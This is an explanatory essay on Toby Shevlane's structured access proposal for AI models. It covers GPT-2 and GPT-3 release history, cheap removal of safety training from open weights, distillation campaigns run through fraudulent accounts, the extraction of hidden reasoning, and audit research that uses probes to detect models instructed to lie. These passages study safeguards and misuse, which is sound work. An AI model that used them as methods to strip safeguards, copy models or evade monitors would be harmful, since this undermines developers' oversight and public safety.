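# Toby Shevlane's structured access proposal as an alternative to releasing AI model weights

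## What Shevlane proposed and where the idea came from

With structured access, an artificial intelligence developer keeps a model on its own computers and lets outsiders use or study it through an interface the developer controls. Toby Shevlane, then a doctoral researcher in law at the University of Oxford, named the approach in 2022. He meant it as a third option for developers who saw their choice as either publishing a model in full or keeping it to themselves.

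A modern AI model is a neural network, and its weights (also called parameters) are numbers, learned in training, that set the strength of the connections inside it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A developer deciding whether to release a model is mainly deciding whether to publish its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. With an application programming interface, or API, a program instead sends an input to a model on someone else's computers and receives the output. Uber, for example, can use an API to build Google's maps into its app without seeing the navigation software behind them.

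Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in the field between 2019 and 2021, describes how AI researchers expected one another to post code and models online with their papers so that others could check the results and build on them. By 2022 the developers of many of the most capable new models had stopped publishing them and shared them with nobody. Developers could neither see nor stop harmful uses of a model they had published, but withholding it meant giving up its benefits and leaving outsiders unable to check whether it was safe.

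Shevlane posted his proposal online on 13 January 2022 as *Structured access to AI capabilities* (2022), calling the approach "structured capability access". The revision of 11 April, *Structured access* (2022), shortened the name to "structured access". He wrote the text as a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* and summarised it in a blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation he belonged to.

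The chapter is mostly about misuse, with a few paragraphs on research by outsiders. Shevlane suggests, for instance, that a researcher could send the developer an analysis tool and get the results back. Outside research is central to the post *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, where he defines structured access as allowing people to "use and study" a system within a structure that prevents misuse and unwanted leaks of information. He argues there that no company working alone can understand the safety and bias problems of a very large model. The interface must therefore both protect the model and allow research, and these aims conflict because a restriction that keeps a thief from copying a model may also keep a researcher from looking inside it. Shevlane recognised this but left open how deep an analysis a developer could permit before it gave away too much.

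The definition in the chapter has two parts. The developer arranges how people may deal with the AI system, through technical measures and often through bureaucratic ones as well, and the arrangement must:

- prevent the user from using the system harmfully, whether on purpose or by accident;
- prevent the user from escaping those limits by modifying the system or reproducing it.

Shevlane calls the measures for the first purpose *use controls* and those for the second *modification and reproduction controls*. The second kind protects the first. Even if a developer keeps a model from learning a dangerous skill during training, anyone with the weights can train it further until it learns that skill, and anyone with the training code and data can build a new version without the safeguards. A model that anyone may download therefore falls outside the definition, however good its safeguards are.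 In principle, a developer could meet both conditions with software that runs on the user's own machine, but Shevlane thought this would be difficult and favored hosting models in the cloud.

### Lending the tool and keeping the information

Shevlane was contributing to an existing debate about "publication norms", or when AI researchers should hold back some of their results. He thought the debate focused too narrowly on which pieces of information to share and which to conceal, as if a model were only information. Borrowing from the philosophy of software, he pointed out that a program is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on the file containing a language model's weights, and with the right computer they can also use it to write the conclusion of an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning.

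If a model were only information, the natural way to limit harm would be to disclose some of it and hide the rest, which works well for facts. Shevlane had earlier worked on structured transparency, the idea of revealing one fact while keeping related facts private. The stock example is a sniffer dog, which shows police whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. Similarly, analysts can draw conclusions about a population from health records without reading any one patient's file.

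Shevlane argues that technical knowledge cannot be separated into a part that enables good uses and a part that enables harmful ones. A weapon's blueprint or a program's code is "how to" information, and the same instructions serve good and bad ends. There is, in his phrase, "no sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good uses only, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for anything. The thesis adds that a developer cannot cut the harmful uses out of a general-purpose model before publishing it, because they draw on the whole model.

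He adds that, in practice, a developer cannot take information back, and the people who receive it can pass it on. Being unable to take it back matters because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. The dilemma is that by the time anyone knows what a technology does to society, it has spread too far to undo. In his thesis, Shevlane considers an apparent exception, when Amazon deleted copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm* from its customers' Kindle readers after finding that it had no right to sell them. But Amazon could do this only because its own software ran on the devices, and a determined reader could have saved the books elsewhere first.

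Shevlane concludes that a developer should let people use the tool but keep the information behind it. He compares this to a keycard, which opens only certain rooms of a building and which the owner can cancel. He acknowledges in a footnote that use and information can never be separated perfectly. An alien who drove a car would learn something about how cars work without seeing a blueprint, and a person who uses a model through a website learns at least that such a model is possible. Such a leak may have mattered a good deal with GPT-3, since no interface controls what competitors do with what they learn. One researcher whom Shevlane interviewed for the thesis thought that nearly all the damage was done as soon as OpenAI published its paper on the model, because the work revealed the gains from making language models larger.

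Shevlane illustrates the failure of partial disclosure with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained it on 147 million conversational exchanges from Reddit, and Microsoft released the weights in three sizes. A model of this type produces probabilities for the next word, and separate code, called the decoder, uses them to pick the words of a reply one at a time. Microsoft withheld the decoder, citing "occasional toxic outputs".

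Microsoft withheld DialoGPT's decoder for barely two months. On the project's code page, it explained that it could not provide the decoder because of toxic replies. From 6 January 2020, it listed decoders written by other people on the same page. The company's project page, *DialoGPT* (2019), mentions one that is ten lines long. Shevlane concludes that this approach gives users either no text at all or everything, and that testing persistence is a poor way to identify responsible people.

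He slightly overstates Microsoft's problem, writing that the outputs were "often" offensive where the company wrote "occasional". The case is also an easy one for his side, because the missing part was generic code that any competent programmer could replace. The failure of this partial release therefore does not prove that every partial release must fail. For that he needs the more general argument that good and bad uses depend on the same weights. A detail in the paper by Zhang and colleagues supports him better. Microsoft also ran an invitation-only demonstration of the chatbot with controls on toxic language, which is close to what Shevlane would later recommend. Because the weights were already public, those controls restricted only the people who chose to use the demonstration.

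### Two precedents

The idea of letting people use a capability without handing it over is older than language models. Some biological laboratories print DNA sequences to order. Most customers want them for research, but someone could order DNA for a biological weapon, so the laboratory has to screen orders before filling them. Customers receive the DNA but not the printer. Shevlane notes that as printers became easier to buy, people began to call for hardware locks that would limit what they can print. The example shows both the strength and the weakness of his approach, because screening works while customers depend on the laboratory, but once they own a printer, any controls have to be built into it.

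His second precedent, from Google, shows how narrowly a company can limit the capability it offers. Barnes and Schwartz (2019), in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, announced a service that finds famous faces in film and video. It recognised only people on a fixed list of several thousand actors and athletes. Customers could not add a name, even for private use, and the celebrities could ask Google to remove them. Google also manually checked that each customer was an established media company, or a partner, with an approved use for professionally made video. Face recognition has an obvious use in surveillance, and a customer with a copy of the software might have used it to identify anyone.

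The service also illustrates recall, in which a host ends access to a capability for every customer at once. Google Cloud deprecated the service on 16 September 2024 and scheduled its shutdown for exactly a year later. The company's notice gives no reason, so the shutdown can't be cited as a case of a developer discovering harm and acting on it.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Two OpenAI releases shaped Shevlane's thinking most. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, but published only a small version with 117 million parameters. It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. In May it described its plan as "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one by one while watching for misuse.

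According to the thesis, the worry began when staff played with the model. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered sitting in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and being alarmed at how good it had become. Cameron said that withholding the model was also partly symbolic, meant to get the field used to caution before it became urgent. OpenAI staff had also read a Google post in January 2019 that listed long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar model, and they wanted to set the terms of the discussion before somebody else did.

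Other researchers soon caught up. According to the thesis, the computing needed to reproduce GPT-2 cost around 25,000 to 50,000 dollars, and a cloud computing team at Google was giving some of it away. Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate, tried to copy the model during his semester break and decided not to publish his version only after talking with OpenAI and a safety researcher. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published a model about as good as the largest GPT-2, and in September the software company Salesforce published a slightly bigger one. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November. Shevlane calls the episode a partial success because it delayed a would-be abuser by about four to seven months.

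Accounts differ on why OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the largest. In a later comment to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI wrote that it gained the confidence to publish when it saw no significant misuse. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also influenced the decision. Both can be true, but the spread of similar models would have been a reason to publish whatever the monitoring had found.

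Shevlane does not count this cautious release as structured access. He classes it as selective disclosure, like DialoGPT, because OpenAI controlled only which files it released and when. After each release, users could do what they liked with the files, including retrain the model, and OpenAI could not take them back. Restricting model size was also a crude way to limit misuse, because a smaller GPT-2 wrote less convincing fake news but was worse at nearly everything else too.

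An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin described the GPT-3 API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". Cameron dated the API to about January 2020, when researchers built an internal service so that more colleagues could try the company's large models. They had noticed that they discovered more about a model when more people used it. The idea that the service might sell came later. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI the year before, and the company was under some pressure to show that it could earn money.

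When OpenAI opened the API to outside customers in June 2020, it gave three reasons for not publishing the weights (OpenAI 2020). Sales would pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations besides big companies could have used the weights. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by refusing or cutting off customers, which it could not do with a published model. Shevlane acknowledges the commercial motive, and he warns in his thesis that calling the API a strategy against misuse is not a claim about what OpenAI's decision-makers had in mind. The leading example of structured access was therefore partly a commercial product, and a company that sells access has to control it whether or not it is worried about misuse.

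The arrangement also depended on GPT-3 being hard to copy, because anyone who disliked OpenAI's rules could have used an equivalent model instead if one had been free to download. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and took over a hundred times as much computation to train. Leahy, who had by then changed his mind and wanted such models open for safety research, was working with the volunteer group EleutherAI to reproduce it. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the group's best model was still only about a ninth of its size.

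The change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 resolved one dispute over researchers' access and started another. Many academics had objected in 2019 that OpenAI was keeping the larger models from the people best placed to find defences. Rowan Zellers, who led the team that built Grover, a rival generator of fake news, told Shevlane that not releasing such models was the biggest danger. Zellers sent his largest version to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. Shevlane considered this very insecure, with good reason, since a single careless or dishonest recipient could have put the file online. The API let researchers test GPT-3 without being trusted with a copy. But they needed OpenAI's permission, and in 2020 the company reported tens of thousands of applicants for an academic programme that it was starting with "a very limited number of researchers".

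## How the controls are meant to prevent misuse and copying

Shevlane divides use controls, the half of structured access that limits what people do with a model, into two kinds. Software-level controls are built into the AI system. A developer might leave a dangerous subject out of the training data, or use a second model to filter certain statements out of the first one's outputs. Procedural controls govern how people get access to the system. The developer can check who is asking and why, give different groups different levels of access, cap the number of queries, monitor what people send, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

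Shevlane gives the example of a developer who doesn't want a language model to give medical diagnoses. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which is a software-level control, but this would also make the model worse at tasks like translating a hospital leaflet. Vetting customers and turning away those who plan to use the model for diagnosis would be more precise, but customers can lie about their plans, so vetting is of little use without monitoring.

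### GPT-3's rules and a chatbot for mathematics

OpenAI relied heavily on procedural controls for GPT-3. It treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam and targeted political advertising. It decided on a third group, which included writing social media posts, case by case, depending on how sensitive the subject was.

Most people would use GPT-3 through an application that another company had built on the API, so OpenAI could also set limits on those applications. It did not want developers to build an open-ended chatbot, but its documentation suggested that a chatbot answering only mathematics questions would probably be acceptable. Shevlane shows how a developer could build one without altering the model. The application stores a template with three sample questions and answers. Two are mathematics questions with correct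 answers. The third is a question about who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election, answered with an apology that the chatbot only deals with mathematics.

Suppose a pupil asks this chatbot who wrote *Hamlet*. The application pastes the question below the three samples and sends the whole text to OpenAI's computers, where GPT-3 predicts how the text is likely to continue. Since the samples answer an off-topic question with an apology, the most likely continuation is another apology, which the application shows to the pupil. OpenAI can also read the prompts sent through the API. If the developer later drops the template and sells a general chatbot, the prompts will look different, and OpenAI can close the account.

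This is a neat illustration, but Shevlane says only that "the hope" is that the model will generalise from the samples. GPT-3 receives the template and the pupil's question as one piece of text, so a cleverly worded question may break the pattern. He also says that OpenAI could notice a change of prompts "in theory", but gives no figures on how often it did. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April 2026 that the leading American companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse had met with "mixed success". Toner (2026) added that stricter prevention makes a product harder to use, which is a drawback for a company selling access.

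### Why use controls fail once people have the weights

None of these measures works on somebody who has their own copy of the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that when a user downloads the weights, the developer loses the ability to monitor use, limit its rate, detect and investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. Software-level controls are included in the download, but users can remove them cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Most users wouldn't need the skill to do this, because one person can remove a model's safeguards and post the result.

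This is why Shevlane's definition also requires modification and reproduction controls. The simplest are to keep the weights and training code unpublished and to protect the servers against theft. A quota on queries can also help, by making it harder to collect enough outputs to train a copy. Customers can still make some modifications through the developer. OpenAI was planning to let customers fine-tune GPT-3 on OpenAI's computers, and Shevlane suggested that a developer could first vet proposed changes for safety.

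A fine-tuning service is a weak point, though. Toh and Jain also cite researchers who used one to remove a model's protections without having its weights. Toh and Jain argue that the host can at least detect such an attack and revoke access to the altered model. This is an advantage over a downloaded model if the host monitors for such attacks.

Could a developer hand over a copy and still control it? Shevlane thought it worth trying, because some software has to run where the user is. A self-driving car can't depend on a good internet connection. He describes three technical protections from the research of the time:

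- **Obfuscation by distillation.** The developer trains a smaller, simpler model on the outputs of the original and ships only the small one. This hides the structure of the original, and the small model is less suited to fine-tuning.
- **Sensitivity to changes.** The developer adds extra weights that make no difference while everyone leaves them alone. If a user alters them, by fine-tuning for example, the model's performance changes drastically.
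- **Encryption of the weights.** The developer trains the model so that it performs well only with a secret key, which can sit on secure hardware. The encrypted weights also resist fine-tuning.

Developers can add ordinary anti-piracy measures to a model that runs on a user's own computer, such as licence keys that expire or hardware that is hard to open. Shevlane still calls local control "an uphill struggle", because the user owns the computer and can attack the protections for as long as they like, unseen by the developer. If the developer hosts the model instead, users have no file to attack, and the developer can watch what they do and respond.

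*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews later attempts to make safeguards survive in published weights, and reports that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes a user can make. Some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge stopped working after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. The team includes staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

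### Taking a capability back

Publishing a model's weights is an extreme case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn what harm a technology does only when it is too late to undo it. A developer can't take back published weights even on the first day, whereas most technologies stay easy to change until businesses and habits have grown up around them.

In his blog post, Shevlane argues that structured access lets a developer learn about harm while it can still act. If a model turns out to have serious negative effects, the developer can withdraw it or restrict its uses. For instance, OpenAI could have moved social media posts from its case-by-case group to its banned group for every customer at once, which it could not do with GPT-2.

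Revocation answers the dilemma only in part. A host can switch off a model instantly, but doing so hurts customers who have built products on it, which is presumably why Google gave a year's notice before closing its celebrity recognition service. A host also sees only prompts and outputs, while much of the harm happens elsewhere. OpenAI could see GPT-3 write a political post without learning that someone had posted it from a thousand fake accounts. Most seriously, revocation works only if the host still has the only copy of the capability.

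### Copying through the interface

Shevlane conceded that using a model always reveals something about it. He noted that a user could exploit this by sending a model many inputs, collecting the outputs and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and developers routinely do it legitimately. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller open-weight versions. A competitor that distills a model without permission may reproduce some of its abilities, though not its exact weights.

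Copying was a minor point in Shevlane's 2022 chapter, but by 2026 it was the subject of a dispute between governments. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven Chinese laboratories. According to the news outlet WDEZ, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

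OpenAI described a smaller campaign the same month in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026). The people behind it wanted the reasoning that the model produces before an answer, which OpenAI hides from users. They worked through the ordinary interface and did not break into any database. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July.

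A quota restrains a person with one account, but the developers were facing organisations with thousands of accounts. Anthropic's February figures work out at roughly 670 exchanges per account, and OpenAI's at four prompts per user. No company could set a quota low enough to stop such use without losing its real customers.

How much the copying achieved is harder to say. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. They wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its open-weight Kimi K3. Their account has at least one problem with dates. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 only at the end of September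 2025, long after R1 was out. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson points out, published no evidence. Anthropic did describe its grounds for naming companies, but it sells a competing product and campaigns for export controls on China.

Moonshot denies that K3 is a copy. The Chinese opinion column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports the company's reply that the gains came mainly from its own model design. The column adds that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved again after the American companies had tightened their defences. That is some evidence against the view that Chinese models depend wholly on distillation, though Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on data that someone had gathered before then. Only Moonshot could settle the matter, by training K3 both with and without the disputed data.

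For Shevlane's argument, whether the safeguards are copied along with the capabilities matters more than who is right about K3. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says more cautiously that distillation can copy capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures. Either way, the original developer's procedural controls don't apply to the new model, because it has a different host, or no host if its makers publish the weights.

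Developers can make copying harder. *Combatting adversarial distillation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes combining changes to the model with monitoring and account bans. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) highlights that, in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that small models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries, so hiding the exact reasoning should slow copying. But attackers adapt, and customers can still train models on the answers.

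O'Shei objects that hiding an AI system's reasoning from copiers also hides it from the person running the system, who may first notice that it is going wrong on a long task by reading that reasoning. This is a small case of the conflict Shevlane left open between protecting a model and letting people examine it.

### Rivals' weights and the question of added risk

Even perfect protection against copying would not stop a rival from publishing something just as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long this takes. He notes the day on which a model's weights became public and counts back to the day when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a combined index of tests. For several major releases the gap was roughly two to six months:

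| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap for 2026 at four months. The true gap may be wider. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public tests overstate open models' performance. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

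So restricting one model delays wider access to frontier capabilities by some months, about as long as the delay that Shevlane called a partial success with GPT-2. The value of that delay depends on what the model adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the relevant risk of publishing a model is its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as a search engine. Withholding a chatbot protects nobody if it only repeats instructions that people can find through a web search. The researchers examined misuses including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the existing research insufficient to determine how large the marginal risk was.

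This is a good objection to restricting models by reflex, and it was a strong one for the models of 2024. It is weaker when models improve quickly, because each release becomes part of the "existing tools" that people compare the next one to. Tse and colleagues adopt the marginal-risk test but warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

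Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case for restriction. In April 2026 the company declined to release the model generally, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. This programme, Project Glasswing, includes Apple, Nvidia and Google, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. It is the kind of structured access Shevlane had in mind, with vetted users and a stated purpose.

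If Mythos Preview could break into software that existing tools could not, the restriction passes the marginal-risk test, because restricting access gave defenders time to repair their systems first. Any such lead was temporary. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By 4 November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. That index measures general ability, so the higher score does not prove that K3.1 Pro is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was.

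Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. More direct evidence about open-weight hacking comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which reported in October 2026 that Z.AI's GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Z.AI had been fairly careful with this model. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let vetted security partners test GLM 5.3, then widened access, and published the weights last. But once the weights were public, Z.AI could no longer respond to Epoch's finding by changing who had the model.

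Moonshot tried to make the published Kimi K3.1 Pro model less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training, which is a software-level use control. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable protections for open weights, because a user can't simply switch back on something the model never learned. But they warn that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies while running it, for example through a search tool.

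Tse and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know which training material gives a model which abilities. Hacking is hard to filter out because it draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which a developer who wants a model to program well has to keep. Willison (2026) records in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered the model through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days, Moonshot could have monitored users and cut them off. Since then, anyone with enough computing power has been able to train any filtered-out material back in without Moonshot knowing.

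## What outsiders can learn about a model through an interface

By the time Shevlane proposed structured access, outsiders had already learned a good deal about GPT-3 by sending it prompts. Shevlane's thesis lists studies that tested the model on high-school mathematics, measured how truthful its answers were, and found a bias against Muslims in its writing. Cameron, the OpenAI employee, recalled that the company's researchers had tried to get GPT-3 to write software, and that users then managed this much better because they designed better prompts.

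Sending inputs and collecting outputs, known as sampling, is the shallowest kind of access. By 2022, OpenAI's API gave slightly deeper access. It also returned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and let users fine-tune GPT-3 on their own data. In his blog post, Shevlane urged developers to go further. They could offer checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, so that outsiders could see when an ability appeared. DeepMind had studied its chess program AlphaZero in this way and found that it learned what the pieces were worth before it learned the basic openings. Developers could also give researchers logins with deeper access than customers get, and run code that researchers submit.

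Letting researchers submit code is the most ambitious of these ideas. It might allow interpretability research without handing over the weights. Such research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. Shevlane could not say how deep it could safely go. Perhaps researchers could examine single neurons, or only the activations (the intermediate values computed on the way to an output) of whole layers.

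GPT-3's API exposed neither the model's activations nor its training data. Connor Leahy told Shevlane about an experiment in which EleutherAI trained a classifier to detect traits such as rudeness from the activations of one layer at a time in its own models. The classifier performed better on deeper layers, except the last, where its performance collapsed. Researchers could not have run this experiment on GPT-3 through the API. Without the training data, they also could not tell whether an impressive answer was new or copied from the internet.

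Usage quotas also limited what researchers could do. One student had to ration her experiments until the end of the month. OpenAI gave one research group free access, and for a couple of weeks the group was the API's third-biggest customer. Because quotas make a model harder to copy, a developer can't simply drop them for everyone.

Unlike publishing a model, hosting it lets the developer collect usage data for research. OpenAI could see which applications ran on GPT-3 and how heavily people used them, and Shevlane thought the company missed an opportunity by not publishing an analysis.

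### What safety researchers used in 2023

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to establish how much access researchers actually need. They divided it into five kinds:

- sampling, which can include seeing the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words;
- fine-tuning;
- inspecting internals such as weights and activations;
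- modifying internals while the model runs, for example by switching off a neuron to see what changes;
- information about the model and its training, along with related versions of it.

They then sorted 66 AI safety papers published since 2020 by how the researchers had reached the models they studied.

| Research area | Own organisation's model | Open-source model | API | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
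| Alignment (making models follow users' preferences) | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 22 | 6 | 6 |

None of the 19 alignment papers relied on an API. Nearly three-quarters of them involved fine-tuning, often of kinds that APIs did not then offer. The table probably overstates how much safety research happens inside companies, because the search started from the publications of five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and then added papers that cited them. Of the 18 papers written only by academics, ten used open-source models and five used an API.

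Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said that access determined which projects they took on. People who evaluate models were fairly content with sampling, but one interviewee said that for interpretability "you'd need everything". Interviewees disagreed about whether a developer could provide that access remotely. One thought researchers could map which parts of a model do what without seeing the actual numbers, while another objected that any such tool would reveal much of the model's architecture.

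Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would provide details of the model and its training, word probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. They left activations out of this core list. That was defensible in 2023, when their interviewees thought interpretability methods were too immature to support confident claims about safety, but they expected researchers to need more access to model internals if the methods improved.

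### The case against black-box audits

An audit here means a structured examination of a system by outsiders. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors needed much more access than companies were giving them. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as word probabilities. White-box access lets an auditor inspect everything in the model, including its weights, and fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made the model and how people use it, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

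A basic objection to black-box audits is that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. An auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding a harmful answer, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model is safe. The auditor also can't examine the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

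White-box access helps partly because it provides gradients, which show how a small change in an input would change the result. An auditor can use them to search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using such methods on an open-source model and then trying the results on the closed ones. This shows that white-box methods are powerful, but also that outsiders can sometimes benefit from them without having white-box access to the model they are testing.

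Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the answers the model gives to conservatives and liberals. White-box access also lets the auditor test whether a classifier can predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

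Casper and colleagues define "de facto white-box" access as the ability to run any analysis on a model remotely without being able to copy its parameters. In their table of auditing techniques, this access permits every technique applied to the model itself, including gradient-based attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning. The other techniques, such as reviewing the training data or source code, need outside-the-box access, which even a full copy of the weights would not provide. The paper criticizes ordinary commercial APIs and presents de facto white-box access as a form of structured access, although its title sounds like a rejection of structured access.

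The table describes an ideal, however. A program with unrestricted access to a model could send back its weights, so a real service has to restrict what it returns. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a ban on returning weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect the model. Returning a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, while other data, such as weights multiplied by activations, might let someone reconstruct the parameters. They call designing an interface that is both flexible and secure an open research problem.

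In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations, but warn that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model. They suggest reducing this risk by providing access through an API or having evaluators work at the developer's site. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a precedent for on-site inspection. Casper and colleagues point out that it employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

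Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more trust in black-box access. They consider it the minimum for a meaningful audit. In their view, it provides evidence that clearly concerns the system's behavior, and the tests are easy to repeat and still work when the developer changes the system's internals. They concede that black-box tests cannot show some things, such as whether a developer follows good practice, but think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary. The two sides agree that some audits need more than black-box access, but it remains an open question which audits do and how much more access they need.

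### How much each layer of access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what outsiders can learn about a model in three kinds of audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied the size of the probe, the number of queries and the depth of access. The probes with the least access received only the model's final answer. Others also received the scores or probabilities behind that answer, and then the model's hidden layers, one at a time, from the output back towards the input.

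In the fairness test, the probe had to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this test. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

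In the manipulation test, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect the switch. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On 1,500 small classifiers, probes that saw only the prediction stayed at about 0.50 however many queries they had. Adding the classifier's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it another 0.06, and adding the hidden layer nearest the input raised it another 0.05.

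The lie detection test used real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe had to pick out the lies. Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that layer, the probe scored 0.92 using 100 example replies, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored using 3,000 examples without the layer.

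These results are encouraging for structured access because they suggest that an interface could provide most of the benefit by returning only a single layer's activations. But on unfamiliar kinds of lie, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On lies in which a model changed its answer to avoid a harmful outcome, some probes did no better than chance, and access to the hidden layers made them slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned features specific to the lies they were trained on. An auditor looking for an unknown kind of deception would face the same difficulty, even with the weights.

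All four language models were open-weight because the method requires someone with every level of access, which only the developer could provide for a proprietary model. The results therefore don't establish how much the internals of the most capable closed models would reveal.

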